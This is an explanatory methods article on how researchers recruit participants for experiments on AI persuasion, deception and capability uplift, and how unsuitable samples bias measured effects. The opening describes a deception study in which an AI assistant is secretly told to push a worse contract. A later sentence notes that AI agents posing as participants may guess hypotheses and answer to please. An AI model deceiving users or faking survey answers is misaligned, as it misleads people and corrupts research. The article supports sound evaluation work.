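# Recruiting human participants for experiments on AI persuasion, deception and capability uplift

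## Who takes part in these experiments and how they are found

In human-participant experiments on artificial intelligence, researchers recruit people, let some of them use or talk with an AI system, and measure what changes. AI companies and governments use the results when they decide how dangerous a system is and whether to release it.

A persuasion experiment measures how far an AI can move people's opinions. Participants might rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argue about it with a chatbot for ten minutes and rate it again, while other participants chat with the same bot about gardening. A deception experiment measures whether an AI can leave people with a false belief, and whether they notice. Researchers might ask participants to choose between two phone contracts with help from an AI assistant secretly instructed to push the worse one, then count how many people take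 it. An uplift experiment measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with having only other resources such as the internet. Researchers might ask people with no biology training to plan a laboratory procedure, giving half of them a chatbot and a search engine and the other half only the search engine, and then have specialists grade the plans. Despite the name, some uplift studies find no improvement, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

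Most such experiments randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which talks with an AI or gets access to one, or to a control group, which does not. Any differences between the groups in age, politics, skill, patience or traits that nobody thought to measure are then due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups get larger. A clear difference in results at the end is therefore good evidence of what the AI did. The average treatment effect is the mean difference that the AI causes across a stated group of people.

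Random assignment happens after people have signed up, so whether the participants are typical of a wider population depends on recruitment. If everyone who signs up is a young programmer who uses chatbots daily, random assignment produces two well-matched groups of young programmers, and the experiment estimates the average treatment effect for those programmers.

Recruitment depends on the task. Researchers can run a ten-minute chat online with thousands of strangers, but they can't do that with a week of laboratory work. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most of the studies used convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

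### Crowdwork platforms

A crowdwork platform is a marketplace where registered members do paid online tasks and studies. Members keep the same account from one study to the next, so the operator builds up a record of each of them. On Connect, a platform run by the American company CloudResearch, the researcher sets the length, the pay and who is eligible. CloudResearch then emails these details to some of the eligible members and lists the study on a dashboard where others can pick it up. Participants follow a link, do the study and submit it, and the researcher approves or rejects each submission. If the researcher does nothing, CloudResearch automatically approves the work within 14 days. A study of 500 people typically fills in an hour or two.

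The platform checks participants' identities. Prolific, a British competitor, uses an outside firm to verify people when they join. It occasionally asks for a short face scan, only between studies, and freezes the account of anyone who doesn't complete it. Researchers don't see these checks. They receive a pseudonymous ID with limited demographic, screening and performance information, and need special approval to ask for names, home addresses or email addresses. They also can't see the room a participant is in, so someone who has passed every check may still have the television on or a chatbot open in another tab.

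Participants earn a fixed sum per approved submission, which rewards finishing quickly. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay at least $8 an hour and should pay at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3 percent for academics and non-profits and about 43 percent for companies. It does not charge researchers for people who give up partway. CloudResearch's Connect has a minimum of $7.50 an hour. *Changes to Connect Pricing* puts Connect's fee at 25 percent for academics and non-profits and 40 percent for everyone else.

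CloudResearch describes Connect's pool as tens of thousands of people. Prolific's is larger, with more than 200,000 active participants in over 40 countries and over a million more people on a waiting list, according to its *Get expert human feedback, fast*. Even a pool that size can run short. Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, a case study that Prolific published to promote its services, describes a persuasion project that needed more than 76,000 participants from the United Kingdom in nine weeks. To keep up the supply, Prolific let people in from the waiting list, advertised the study to members and reworded its description during recruitment. People who joined late therefore probably had less experience of paid studies than those who joined early, and may have responded to a different advertisement. Random assignment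 still protects the comparison between groups, provided it continues throughout recruitment, but it is harder to say what mix of people the result describes.

Much of the older literature relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). MTurk had been shrinking for years, and an organiser of its workers, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, said that many had moved to competing platforms. It is unclear how many of them researchers now recruit elsewhere. Before the closure, CloudResearch estimated that less than 15 percent of participants overlapped between MTurk and Connect. Findings from MTurk are therefore mostly about different people from those a researcher would recruit today.

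### Opt-in panels and exchanges

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take paid surveys, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in it. Crowdworkers also volunteer, but recruiting from a panel often involves more intermediaries, because panel companies sell access to their members through an exchange, which resells it to anyone who needs survey respondents.

The Swedish company Cint, which absorbed the American exchange Lucid, describes its own exchange as the largest. In its *ESOMAR 36*, a set of answers to a standard industry questionnaire, Cint reports more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels between them. These suppliers invite respondents by email, by text message or through a link inside an app. Some respondents don't belong to a panel and instead accept a survey in return for a reward while, for example, playing an online game. Cint's software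 shows each person a few screening questions and looks for a survey that needs someone like them. If the first survey is full or the person doesn't qualify, the software tries another, on average five times before the session ends. After the survey, the supplier provides the reward, which may be cash, a gift card, loyalty points or a donation to charity.

The researcher pays per completed survey and usually has little say in what the respondent gets. Cint's *Theorem*, a self-service product for American samples, costs $1.50 per completed survey of under 15 minutes. Cint's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) records 143 million completed surveys and €290 million of customer spending, or about €2 a survey, though some of that may be for advertising measurement rather than ordinary research. Cint's own net sales were €150 million. If the rest went to suppliers, they had roughly €1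 per survey to split with the respondent.

Suppliers and the exchange both check who respondents are. Cint validates email addresses, looks at device and location data, blocks duplicate entries and scores each session for signs of fraud. Most of these checks concern the device and its behaviour, and are weaker evidence of identity than a face scan. A buyer can see which supplier sent each respondent and can block suppliers. Neither the buyer nor Cint can see how a supplier decides what to record about its members. Cint does not collect the answers to the main survey, so the researcher is largely responsible for spotting bad ones.

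### Probability panels

A survey company recruits a probability panel by drawing households at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Each household on the list has a known chance of selection, and people cannot sign themselves up.

Ipsos (2026) describes how it recruits members for KnowledgePanel, its American survey panel. The company samples addresses from the US Postal Service's delivery file and sends an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and a second letter, then telephones households that haven't replied if it can match a number to the address. People can join on paper, by phone or online, and a household with no internet connection gets a free device and free access. New members fill in a profile and then get survey invitations by email, usually no more than one a week. The regular rewards are raffles and sweepstakes, with something extra for longer surveys.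 Other companies put cash in the envelope. SSRS (2026), an American survey firm, sends a letter with a visible dollar bill and promises $10 for a short first survey, and only then asks people to join its panel. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also sends interviewers to people's homes for its AmeriSpeak panel.

Most people invited to join a probability panel still don't join. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports 635,000 households sampled for recruitment and 20,354 new members profiled, about 32 people per thousand households. Once people have joined, an average of 65 percent complete a survey that stays open for five days or more. The American Statistical Association (2026) lists response rates of 2.3 to 3.3 percent for AmeriSpeak surveys between June and December 2025. These rates reflect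 refusals to join the panel as well as refusals to take the survey. A probability panel therefore consists of the small part of a random sample that was willing to join. The comparisons of suppliers later on examine how much that willingness distorts results.

KnowledgePanel is also limited by its size. It had 61,073 active members in an average month of 2025, fewer than the number of participants Prolific supplied for the persuasion project.

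Prices also vary widely. For an academic team, a ten-minute survey of 1,000 American adults costs about $2,080 on Connect at the typical $10 an hour, and about $2,670 on Prolific at the recommended $12 an hour, including fees. Through Cint's Theorem it costs $1,500. RAND, a research institute that runs a probability panel of 13,000 adults, lists the same job at $37,000. Teams with only a few questions can instead buy space in a shared survey, which NORC offers on AmeriSpeak at $1,000 per question for the first five, according to an undated brochure. Shared surveys suit opinion polls but are not much use for an experiment that needs a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot.

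### Quotas and weights

Researchers have two common ways of making a lopsided sample look more like the population. One is to recruit a quota sample, for which the supplier fixes in advance how many people it needs of each age, sex and ethnicity, and turns away volunteers once their category is full. The low-priced "representative" or "census-matched" samples that Prolific, Connect and Cint advertise are generally quota samples. Theorem, for example, matches on age, gender, ethnicity and region.

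Analysts weight the answers after collecting the data. If 60 percent of respondents have a degree but only 40 percent of the population does, the analyst multiplies each graduate's answer by 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and everyone else's by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, so that graduates make up 40 percent of the weighted sample. To match several traits, Ipsos uses raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time. Adjusting for the second trait slightly worsens the match on the first, so the process repeats until all the traits match. Ipsos also trims extreme weights where necessary so that a few unusual respondents don't dominate the result.

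Both methods correct only for the traits on the list. If the over-65s who join a crowdwork platform are much more comfortable with computers than other people their age, filling the over-65 quota just adds more people like them. This is a problem for experiments on AI because familiarity with chatbots may well change how someone responds to one, and standard quotas don't cover it.

### Local advertising, expert networks and staff

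Some experiments need people in a room, or people with rare skills. Suppliers publish much less about these routes.

For in-person trials, researchers advertise locally through posters, university mailing lists or social media advertisements aimed at one city. Applicants fill in a screening form, and those who qualify come in, show identification if the study requires it, and sign a consent form. The research team pays them directly, by the hour or by the visit, often with a bonus for finishing. The team can observe much more than online researchers can, including who came, what they did with their hands and what was on the screen, and it can collect phones at the door. However, the pool is limited to people who live nearby and have free time during working hours, so in a university town many participants are students.

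Expert networks are brokers that keep directories of professionals, mainly so that investors and consultants can pay for an hour of a specialist's time. Research teams can use them too. The team describes the expertise it needs, the broker approaches candidates, and the team picks from short profiles, sometimes after a screening call. The broker checks employment history to some degree, bills the team and pays the expert. It usually gives prices by quote. A job title is weak evidence of practical skill, so a careful team also tests candidates itself. Crowdwork platforms have entered this market as well, and Prolific now offers "domain experts" and recommends paying them above its normal rates.

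The last route is to recruit the organisation's own staff. An AI company that wants to know whether a model helps biologists can ask the biologists it employs. It has already checked who they are and what they have studied, and it pays them a salary whether or not they finish. It can also show them material it would not send to strangers, and log everything they do. But staff know the product unusually well and may guess which result their employer would like. They may also find it hard to refuse to take part.

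### Internal, external and construct validity

Researchers classify the ways a study can mislead by the type of validity each one damages. This classification comes from the social sciences. Paskov and colleagues apply it to trials of AI, as does *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

Internal validity is the degree to which the difference between the groups comes from the AI. Control-group contamination, in which participants assigned to work without AI use it anyway, threatens internal validity. The researchers then compare people who have AI with people who have somewhat less of it, and if AI helps with the task, they will usually underestimate its effect.

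External validity is the degree to which an effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. A convenience sample of frequent chatbot users threatens external validity because these users may get more out of a model than most people would. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which population they intend their findings to cover.

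Construct validity is the degree to which the elements of a study, including its participants, match the concepts they are meant to represent. For example, a trial may claim to measure how AI affects novices, defined as people with no more than a stated amount of training in the field. If a third of its "novices" took laboratory courses at university and left that off the screening form, the trial has measured the effect on a mix of novices and people with more training, even with perfect randomisation and no contamination.

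Protecting one kind of validity can weaken another. A supervised room with no phones keeps the control group away from chatbots, but it limits the trial to people who can get to that room, perhaps for weeks. An online sample can cover a whole country, but the researcher has to trust participants in the control group who say they didn't use chatbots.

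## How the wrong participants change a measured effect

How much unsuitable participants distort a measured effect depends on how many there are and how they respond to the treatment. The main cases can be described with short formulas. The numbers below are invented for illustration unless they are attributed to a named study.

### Participants who don't take in the treatment

Suppose that ten minutes with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who read its messages. A share p of the sample consists of other respondents, such as people who click through without reading, or software. Random assignment puts about the same share of them in each group, so the study measures a weighted average:

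observed effect = (1 − p) × (effect on real, attentive people) + p × (effect on the rest)

Suppose a treatment has an average effect of 10 points on the intended participants and no effect on the wrong ones. If 20 percent of the sample are the wrong participants, the measured average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

The smaller effect is also harder to detect. The number of people a study needs is proportional to the variance of the answers (a measure of how much they scatter) divided by the square of the effect. If the variance stays the same, the sample must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p)², which is 1/0.8², or 1.56. With a standard deviation of 20 points and the usual targets (5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), a 10-point effect takes about 63 people per group and an 8-point effect about 98. People who answer at random may also increase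 the variance. If their answers spread evenly over the whole scale, the study needs about 120 people per group, nearly twice the original 63.

Comparing only people who pass attention checks doesn't necessarily recover the 10 points, because the checks misclassify some people. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed a 2011 experiment in which 376 members of an online panel read one of two versions of an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, one stressing free speech and the other public safety. The public safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points in the full sample, and by 39.7 points among people who passed all four attention checks. Nakamura and Imai estimated the effect on people who were paying attention at 47.9 points. By the formula above, about three quarters of the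 sample were attentive.

They estimated this share from the agreement between three checks. If each check makes its mistakes independently, attentiveness is the only reason people who pass one check tend to pass the others. They could then use the pattern of agreement to estimate how many people are attentive and how often each check is wrong. Poor reading skills could violate the independence assumption by making an attentive person fail all three checks. The method also assumes that the treatment has no average effect on inattentive people. The result is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 62 points.

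Participants can also fail a check without having ignored the treatment. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in several countries about AI regulation, about 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding check. If the other 39 percent had chosen at random, preferences among those who passed would have looked about 1.6 times as strong as in the full sample. Their preferences were only slightly stronger, so many of those who failed had probably read enough to give a meaningful answer.

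### Participants who guess the hypothesis

Some participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. AI agents answering as participants may do the same if they infer the hypothesis from the questions. These responses inflate the measured effect when they shift by more than the true effect. If 5 percent of the sample shift by 30 points this way, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 points. If the chatbot persuades nobody, the measured effect is still 1.5 points.

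The two errors can partly cancel. If 20 percent of participants are inattentive, 5 percent are obliging and 75 percent respond normally, the study measures an effect of 9 points. A believable result is therefore only weak evidence that the sample is good.

Obliging participants bias the comparison only if they shift more in one group than in the other. If the control group in a persuasion experiment chats about gardening, its members have little idea which way they are supposed to move, so the bias remains. Giving both groups the same hint would reduce it. Uplift trials have a related problem because participants know whether they have AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers can hide this from graders but usually not from participants. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder, and someone denied it may give up early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled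 Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends logging time and activity in both groups. Extra effort is a source of bias when the goal is to measure the model's knowledge, but it may be part of the effect AI has in ordinary use.

### Control participants who use AI

Suppose 20 percent of people complete a task without AI and 40 percent complete it with AI, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group use AI anyway, the control group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 percent, and the measured effect falls to 15 points.

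An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients probably can't get the drug. The contrast is weaker for treatments that are mostly conversation. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in mental health trials, about one in eight control participants typically received the active treatment. At that rate, the gap in the example would be 17.5 points.

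An analyst who knows how many people in each group used AI can correct for this:

effect = (difference in success) ÷ (difference in the share using AI)

In this example, the effect is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 20 points. The same formula works when some people in the treatment group ignore the AI. If a tenth of the group does, its success rate falls to 38 percent, the gap to 13 points and the divisor to 0.65, which again gives an effect of 20 points.

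The correction assumes that group assignment affects the outcome only through AI use, and that the researchers have measured that use correctly, although people who broke the rules have a reason to lie about it. It also assumes that AI helps rule-breakers as much as everyone else. *Poisson regression with adjustment for contamination and non-compliance in cohort studies* presents a similar correction for medical research, based on the same assumption.

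That last assumption is doubtful for AI because the people who secretly use a chatbot may be the best at using it. Suppose that the quarter of participants who would break the rules succeed 60 percent of the time with AI and the rest succeed 33.3 percent of the time, while both succeed 20 percent of the time without it. The treatment group still averages 40 percent, but the control group now averages 30. Dividing the 10-point gap by 0.75 gives 13.3 points, which is the correct effect for people who follow the rules, but the average effect across everyone is still 20 points. In a trial meant to inform a decision about dangerous capabilities, the rule-breakers left out of the 13.3-point estimate may be the people who matter most.

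Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. If participants in the treatment group secretly use a stronger model than the one under test, the measured effect of the tested model will include the stronger model's help. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that a larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias.

A larger sample helps with lost precision. The protocol of a neurosurgical trial, *Intraoperative ultrasound-guided compared to stereotactic navigated ventriculoperitoneal shunt placement*, divides the planned sample size by (1 − c − d)², where c is the share of the control group expected to receive the treatment and d is the share of the treatment group expected not to. With c at 25 percent and d at zero, the trial needs 1.78 times as many people. Correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't remove the need for more people, because dividing by 0.75 increases both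 the effect and its uncertainty. A result of 15 points, plus or minus 6, becomes 20, plus or minus 8.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the uncorrected comparison first. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to do. The corrected figure then serves as a check. That seems right, as long as readers understand that the uncorrected figure measures the effect of offering AI to a group in which some people already have it.

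Training participants to use the AI reduces the number who ignore it, but can introduce another bias. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that training only the treatment group may also teach that group some chemistry or biology. The AI's measured effect would then include the effect of those lessons, unless the control group received the training too.

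### A different mix of people

Even attentive, honest participants can give the wrong average effect if they differ from the population in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose a chatbot moves people without a firm opinion by 12 points and people with a firm opinion by 4. In a population where 60 percent have no firm opinion, the average treatment effect is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points. A panel that attracts politically engaged people might have only 30 percent without a firm opinion, and the same experiment would then give 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points. If more than 60 percent of the panel had no firm opinion, the experiment would overstate the effect.

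Reweighting can correct this. The analyst counts each undecided participant 0.6/0.3 = 2 times and each committed one 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times, which brings the average back to 8.8. The weighting also raises the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1.43, so 1,000 participants give about as precise an estimate as 700 from a panel with the right mix.

The repair works if three things hold:

- The researchers measured the trait before the treatment and know how common it is in the population. There is no census of firm opinions, so even a team that asks about them may not know what to weight to.
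- The panel includes enough people of each kind. No weight can stand in for people who are absent.
- Panel members respond like other people of their kind. If undecided people on the panel move by 8 points and undecided people elsewhere by 12, perfect weights give 6.4 instead of 8.8.

Familiarity with AI, which standard quotas leave out, can also change quickly. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners would probably gain little from a chatbot, but might do much better after six months of learning to use it. The right sample weights may therefore change even if the population's age, sex and education stay the same.

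### Excluding people after the treatment

Researchers can safely drop participants they suspect are unsuitable if they base the decision on something measured before the treatment. The treatment can't have affected who passed an earlier check, so the remaining groups are still comparable, although the result now describes only the kind of people who pass.

A check after the treatment, unlike one before it, can bias the measured effect, because the treatment may influence who fails. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on support for a policy. Half of each group are sceptics, who score 40, and half are supporters, who score 60, so both groups average 50. In the treatment group, the chatbot's arguments annoy some of the sceptics, who stop reading and fail a question about the conversation. In the control group, some of the supporters get bored with a conversation about gardening and fail. If 20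 percent of each group fails and is excluded, the treatment group averages (0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 60)/0.8 = 52.5 and the control group averages (0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60)/0.8 = 47.5. The exclusions create an apparent effect of 5 points, even though the failure rates are equal.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how large the distortion can get with real people. They recruited 1,234 participants on MTurk and showed them a short biography of a state judge. Half saw a version that said Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to the judge's politics, which they had asked about after showing the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise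 support by 0.26 points among people who felt close and lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. Both results were statistically significant but biased. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group.

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published from 2012 to 2014 in three leading political science journals. They found that 47 percent selected on, or controlled for, something the treatment could have affected.

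People can also fail a check for reasons other than inattention. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 MTurk participants. Some read that a nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and a conventional strike 70 percent. The check marked them correct if they called the nuclear option "moderately" more effective and wrong if they said "much" more, so people could fail because they thought 20 points was a large difference. The original study had dropped those who failed. When Aronow and colleagues kept them, approval of a nuclear strike was about as high when the conventional strike had a 70 percent chance of success as when it had a 45 percent chance.

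Uplift trials face this problem when researchers catch control participants using AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed removing these participants, among other remedies. In the earlier example, removing them leaves a control group with a 20 percent success rate and a correct gap of 20 points, provided the rule-breakers would have done as well as the others without AI. But they may be weaker participants who turned to AI because they were stuck. If their success rate without AI would have been 8 percent, against 24 percent for the others, the remaining control group is unusually strong and the gap is only 16 points. If the rule-breakers are stronger than average, the gap comes out too large.

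Moving every question to the start can create another problem, because an early question can change how people react to the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this risk in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Asking people how much they trust AI just before they talk to one could have this effect, while a neutral attention check is less likely to. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on TikTok and American views of China, excludes people only if they fail checks given before the treatment. One of these checks tells them to pick two film genres regardless of their taste.

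### Dropout and bounds

Participants who drop out create the same problem as participants whom researchers exclude, except that their answers are missing. Differential attrition, where more people drop out of one group than another, is likely when one group has a more tiring or frustrating task. Researchers often can't tell exactly how much it has changed the result, but they can calculate the largest and smallest values the effect could have.

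Suppose researchers assign 100 people to each group, and 90 finish in the control group and 80 in the treatment group. The control finishers average 52 points and the treatment finishers average 60, a difference of 8. If everyone who finished the treatment would also have finished the control task, then 10 of the 90 control finishers would have quit the treatment, and the other 80 are comparable with the 80 treatment finishers. The analyst can't identify those 10, so she calculates the effect for both extremes. If the 10 highest control scores average 88, removing them lowers the control average to 47.5 and gives an effect of 12.5. If the 10 lowest average 16, removing them raises the control average to 56.5 and gives an effect of 3.5. The effect on people who would finish in either group is therefore between 3.5 and 12.5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

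The economist David Lee published this method in 2009. Aronow and colleagues give a version that doesn't need the assumption about who would have finished. It trims a fraction of the finishers in both groups. For each group, the fraction is the other group's dropout rate divided by the group's own completion rate. In the example, the analyst trims 10/80, or 12.5 percent, of the treatment group's finishers and 20/90, or 22 percent, of the control group's. The resulting range is wider. If half of each group drops out, the fraction reaches one, so the bounds are useless.

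The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* is to reweight the results and compute trimming bounds if dropout rates differ significantly between groups. This is better than ignoring dropout, but dropout can bias the result even when the rates are equal, as the example of the sceptics and supporters shows. Comparing the pre-treatment characteristics of the people who remain in each group can reveal such bias but can't rule it out, because the groups may differ in something nobody measured.

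### The same person more than once

Many experiments collect several results from each participant, for example by having everyone discuss four topics. Someone who is easy to persuade on one topic may be easy to persuade on the next, so four conversations with one person are less informative than four conversations with different people. If each person stays in the same group throughout, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be with independent results by a factor known as the design effect:

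design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. With 500 people, four conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 2,000 conversations carry as much information as 800 independent ones. An analyst who treats them as 2,000 independent conversations will report a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) that is too small by a factor of 1.58. If there is no real effect, the analyst will find a "significant" one about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

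The remedy is to cluster the standard errors by person, which treats each person, rather than each conversation, as an independent draw. Clustering is also right when the same person works with AI in some rounds and without it in others. That design can be more precise than the formula suggests, because stable differences between people cancel out.

To cluster results by participant, the researcher must know which results came from the same person. On a crowdwork platform, a stable participant ID identifies them. The ID doesn't help if one person has two accounts, or enters through two panels on an exchange and gets past the duplicate checks. That person may also be assigned to both groups and see the treatment before answering as a control.

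The same formula applies to groups of people who influence each other. To stop classmates from sharing an AI's answers, researchers can assign whole classes to one condition. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* explains that this requires a larger sample and introduces other risks of bias. With classes of 25 and a within-class correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so the trial needs more than twice as many people as one that assigns students individually. In the earlier example, a sample only 1.78 times as large made up for the precision lost to 25 percent contamination, but it did not remove the bias.

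### The direction of each bias

| Problem | Direction of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't take in the treatment | Towards zero | 10 points reads as 8 |
| Participants guess the hypothesis and oblige | Towards the expected result | 10 points reads as 11 |
| Control participants use AI | Usually towards zero | 20 points reads as 15 |
| The panel has too many people who respond weakly | Towards zero; the reverse if it has too many who respond strongly | 8.8 points reads as 6.4 |
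| Researchers exclude people using a check after the treatment | Either way | 0 points reads as 5 |
| People drop out at different rates or for different reasons | Either way | 8 points could be anything from 3.5 to 12.5 |
| Analysts treat repeated results from one person as independent | No shift on average, but too much certainty | False positives rise from 5 percent to over 20 percent |

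## Comparisons of samples from different suppliers

Researchers can measure how suppliers differ by giving the same questionnaire to participants from each one. The results bear on whether a sample matches the population on levels, such as the share of people who have a degree or support a policy, and on whether an experiment gives the same effect in the sample as in the population. A sample can differ from the population on levels and still give the right effect. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 in the population and 60 on a crowdwork platform. If a chatbot raises everyone's support by 5 points, an experiment on the platform will overestimate the population's support by 10 points both before and after the chatbot is used, but will still measure the 5-point effect correctly.

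Levels matter in AI studies whenever the result is itself a share, such as the percentage of people who can't tell that a chatbot is lying to them.

### Accuracy against official figures

*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023), a Pew Research Center study, compared six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from probability panels. The other three were opt-in samples, drawn from an exchange, a single panel, and a blend of the two. The opt-in samples had the same quotas on age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Mercer and Lau weighted all six samples in the same way, then checked the answers to 28 questions, on topics such as voting, health, work and family, against official statistics.

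Over the 28 questions, survey estimates differed from official statistics by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the probability panels (2.3, 2.5 and 3.0) and 5.8 points on the opt-in samples (5.0, 6.1 and 6.4). The interviews took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Pew runs one of the three probability panels itself, but it asked every sample the same questions and weighted them all the same way.

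Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who answer "yes" to almost anything. Official data show that only 0.1 percent of American adults received three or four of the four government benefits in the survey, yet 6 to 9 percent of opt-in respondents said they had. The errors were largest among people who gave their age as 18 to 29 (11.2 points) or said they were Hispanic (10.8 points), and smallest among those over 65 (2.6 points). Pew Research Center suggests that some respondents pick whatever answer seems least likely to get them screened out, and also misreport their age and ethnicity. This undermines weighting, which relies on self-reported demographics. For example, a 50-year-old who says he is 22 is weighted as a young adult.

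### Differences among opt-in suppliers

Opt-in suppliers also differ a good deal from each other. *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels* (Raynes and Marlar) describes a 2023 experiment in which the polling company Gallup asked six opt-in panels for 1,000 adults each, with quotas on age, gender, region, education and ethnicity. Only three panels came close to the quotas, and the other three also did worse on other measures of quality. After weighting, however, all six matched the population on the quota traits. The share of women, for example, was between 49.8 and 51.3 percent on every panel, against a target of 51. Weighted demographics are therefore almost useless for judging a panel's quality. Gallup didn't name the panels, so its results don't help a researcher choose between them.

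Gallup later compared seven opt-in suppliers (7,069 people, spring 2025) with its own probability panel (2,220 people, autumn 2025). It counted warning signs of careless answering, such as finishing very fast or giving the same answer to a long run of questions. People on the opt-in panels averaged 1.9 warning signs, compared with 0.7 on Gallup's panel (Raynes and Marlar, 2026, *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*). The opt-in survey was somewhat longer and had slightly different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

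Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave an eight-minute survey to American adults from five sources, with no demographic quotas and no funding from the suppliers. They counted respondents as high-quality if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, wrote nothing meaningless, showed no sign of being duplicates and didn't admit to answering carelessly. The share of high-quality respondents was 68 percent on Prolific, 62 percent on MTurk filtered through CloudResearch, 53 percent on panels bought through the survey company Qualtrics, 53 percent among psychology students and 26 percent on unfiltered MTurk. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 through CloudResearch, $4.36 on unfiltered MTurk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. The definition is strict and a bit unfair to the students, many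 of whom failed it because they had opened the survey, closed it and started again.

A supplier with attentive members may still have an unrepresentative membership. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 13,053 people between June 2022 and November 2023. Samples with demographic quotas tended to be more representative, but their respondents were often less attentive and honest. Lucid, now part of Cint, and a panel called Forthright came closest to the study's benchmark, the long-running academic American National Election Studies, on both demographics and attitudes. Response quality was highest on Prolific and Connect, intermediate on Forthright, and lowest on Lucid and unfiltered MTurk. MTurk, which has since closed, was also unrepresentative.

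About 70 percent of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a phone, compared with under 10 percent elsewhere, which might explain some of the difference in attention. However, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) compared MTurk, Prolific, Pollfish and Qualtrics and found that attentiveness varied significantly by platform but not by device. How a supplier gets its members may matter more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026) audited ten suppliers and found that human respondents gave better answers on panels that recruit their own members than on exchanges.

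### Whether experimental effects carry over

The evidence on whether effects replicate across samples is more encouraging. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) reports 2015 MTurk replications of 12 survey experiments that other researchers had run on random samples, nearly all of them national. Most of the experiments tried to shift people's views on a political subject, such as gun control, immigration or free trade, by giving them information or an argument. Across 40 pairs of effects, the correlation between the original and MTurk results was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant on MTurk, all in the same direction as the originals.

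Other teams have found much the same. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, ran 20 experiments on both MTurk and a population-based sample, and Coppock gives the correlation between the two sets of results as 0.75. Coppock and McClellan (2019) repeated classic experiments on Lucid and got effects very similar to the originals, but warn that what worked for one experiment may not work for the next. Stagnaro and colleagues included a well-known experiment in which people are less willing to spend money on "welfare" than on the poor, and the effect appeared in all nine of their samples, including MTurk.

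This agreement may arise because a given message moves nearly everyone by about the same amount, so it hardly matters who takes part. Alternatively, people may respond very differently, but the traits that make someone persuadable may be unrelated to whether they join a crowdwork platform.

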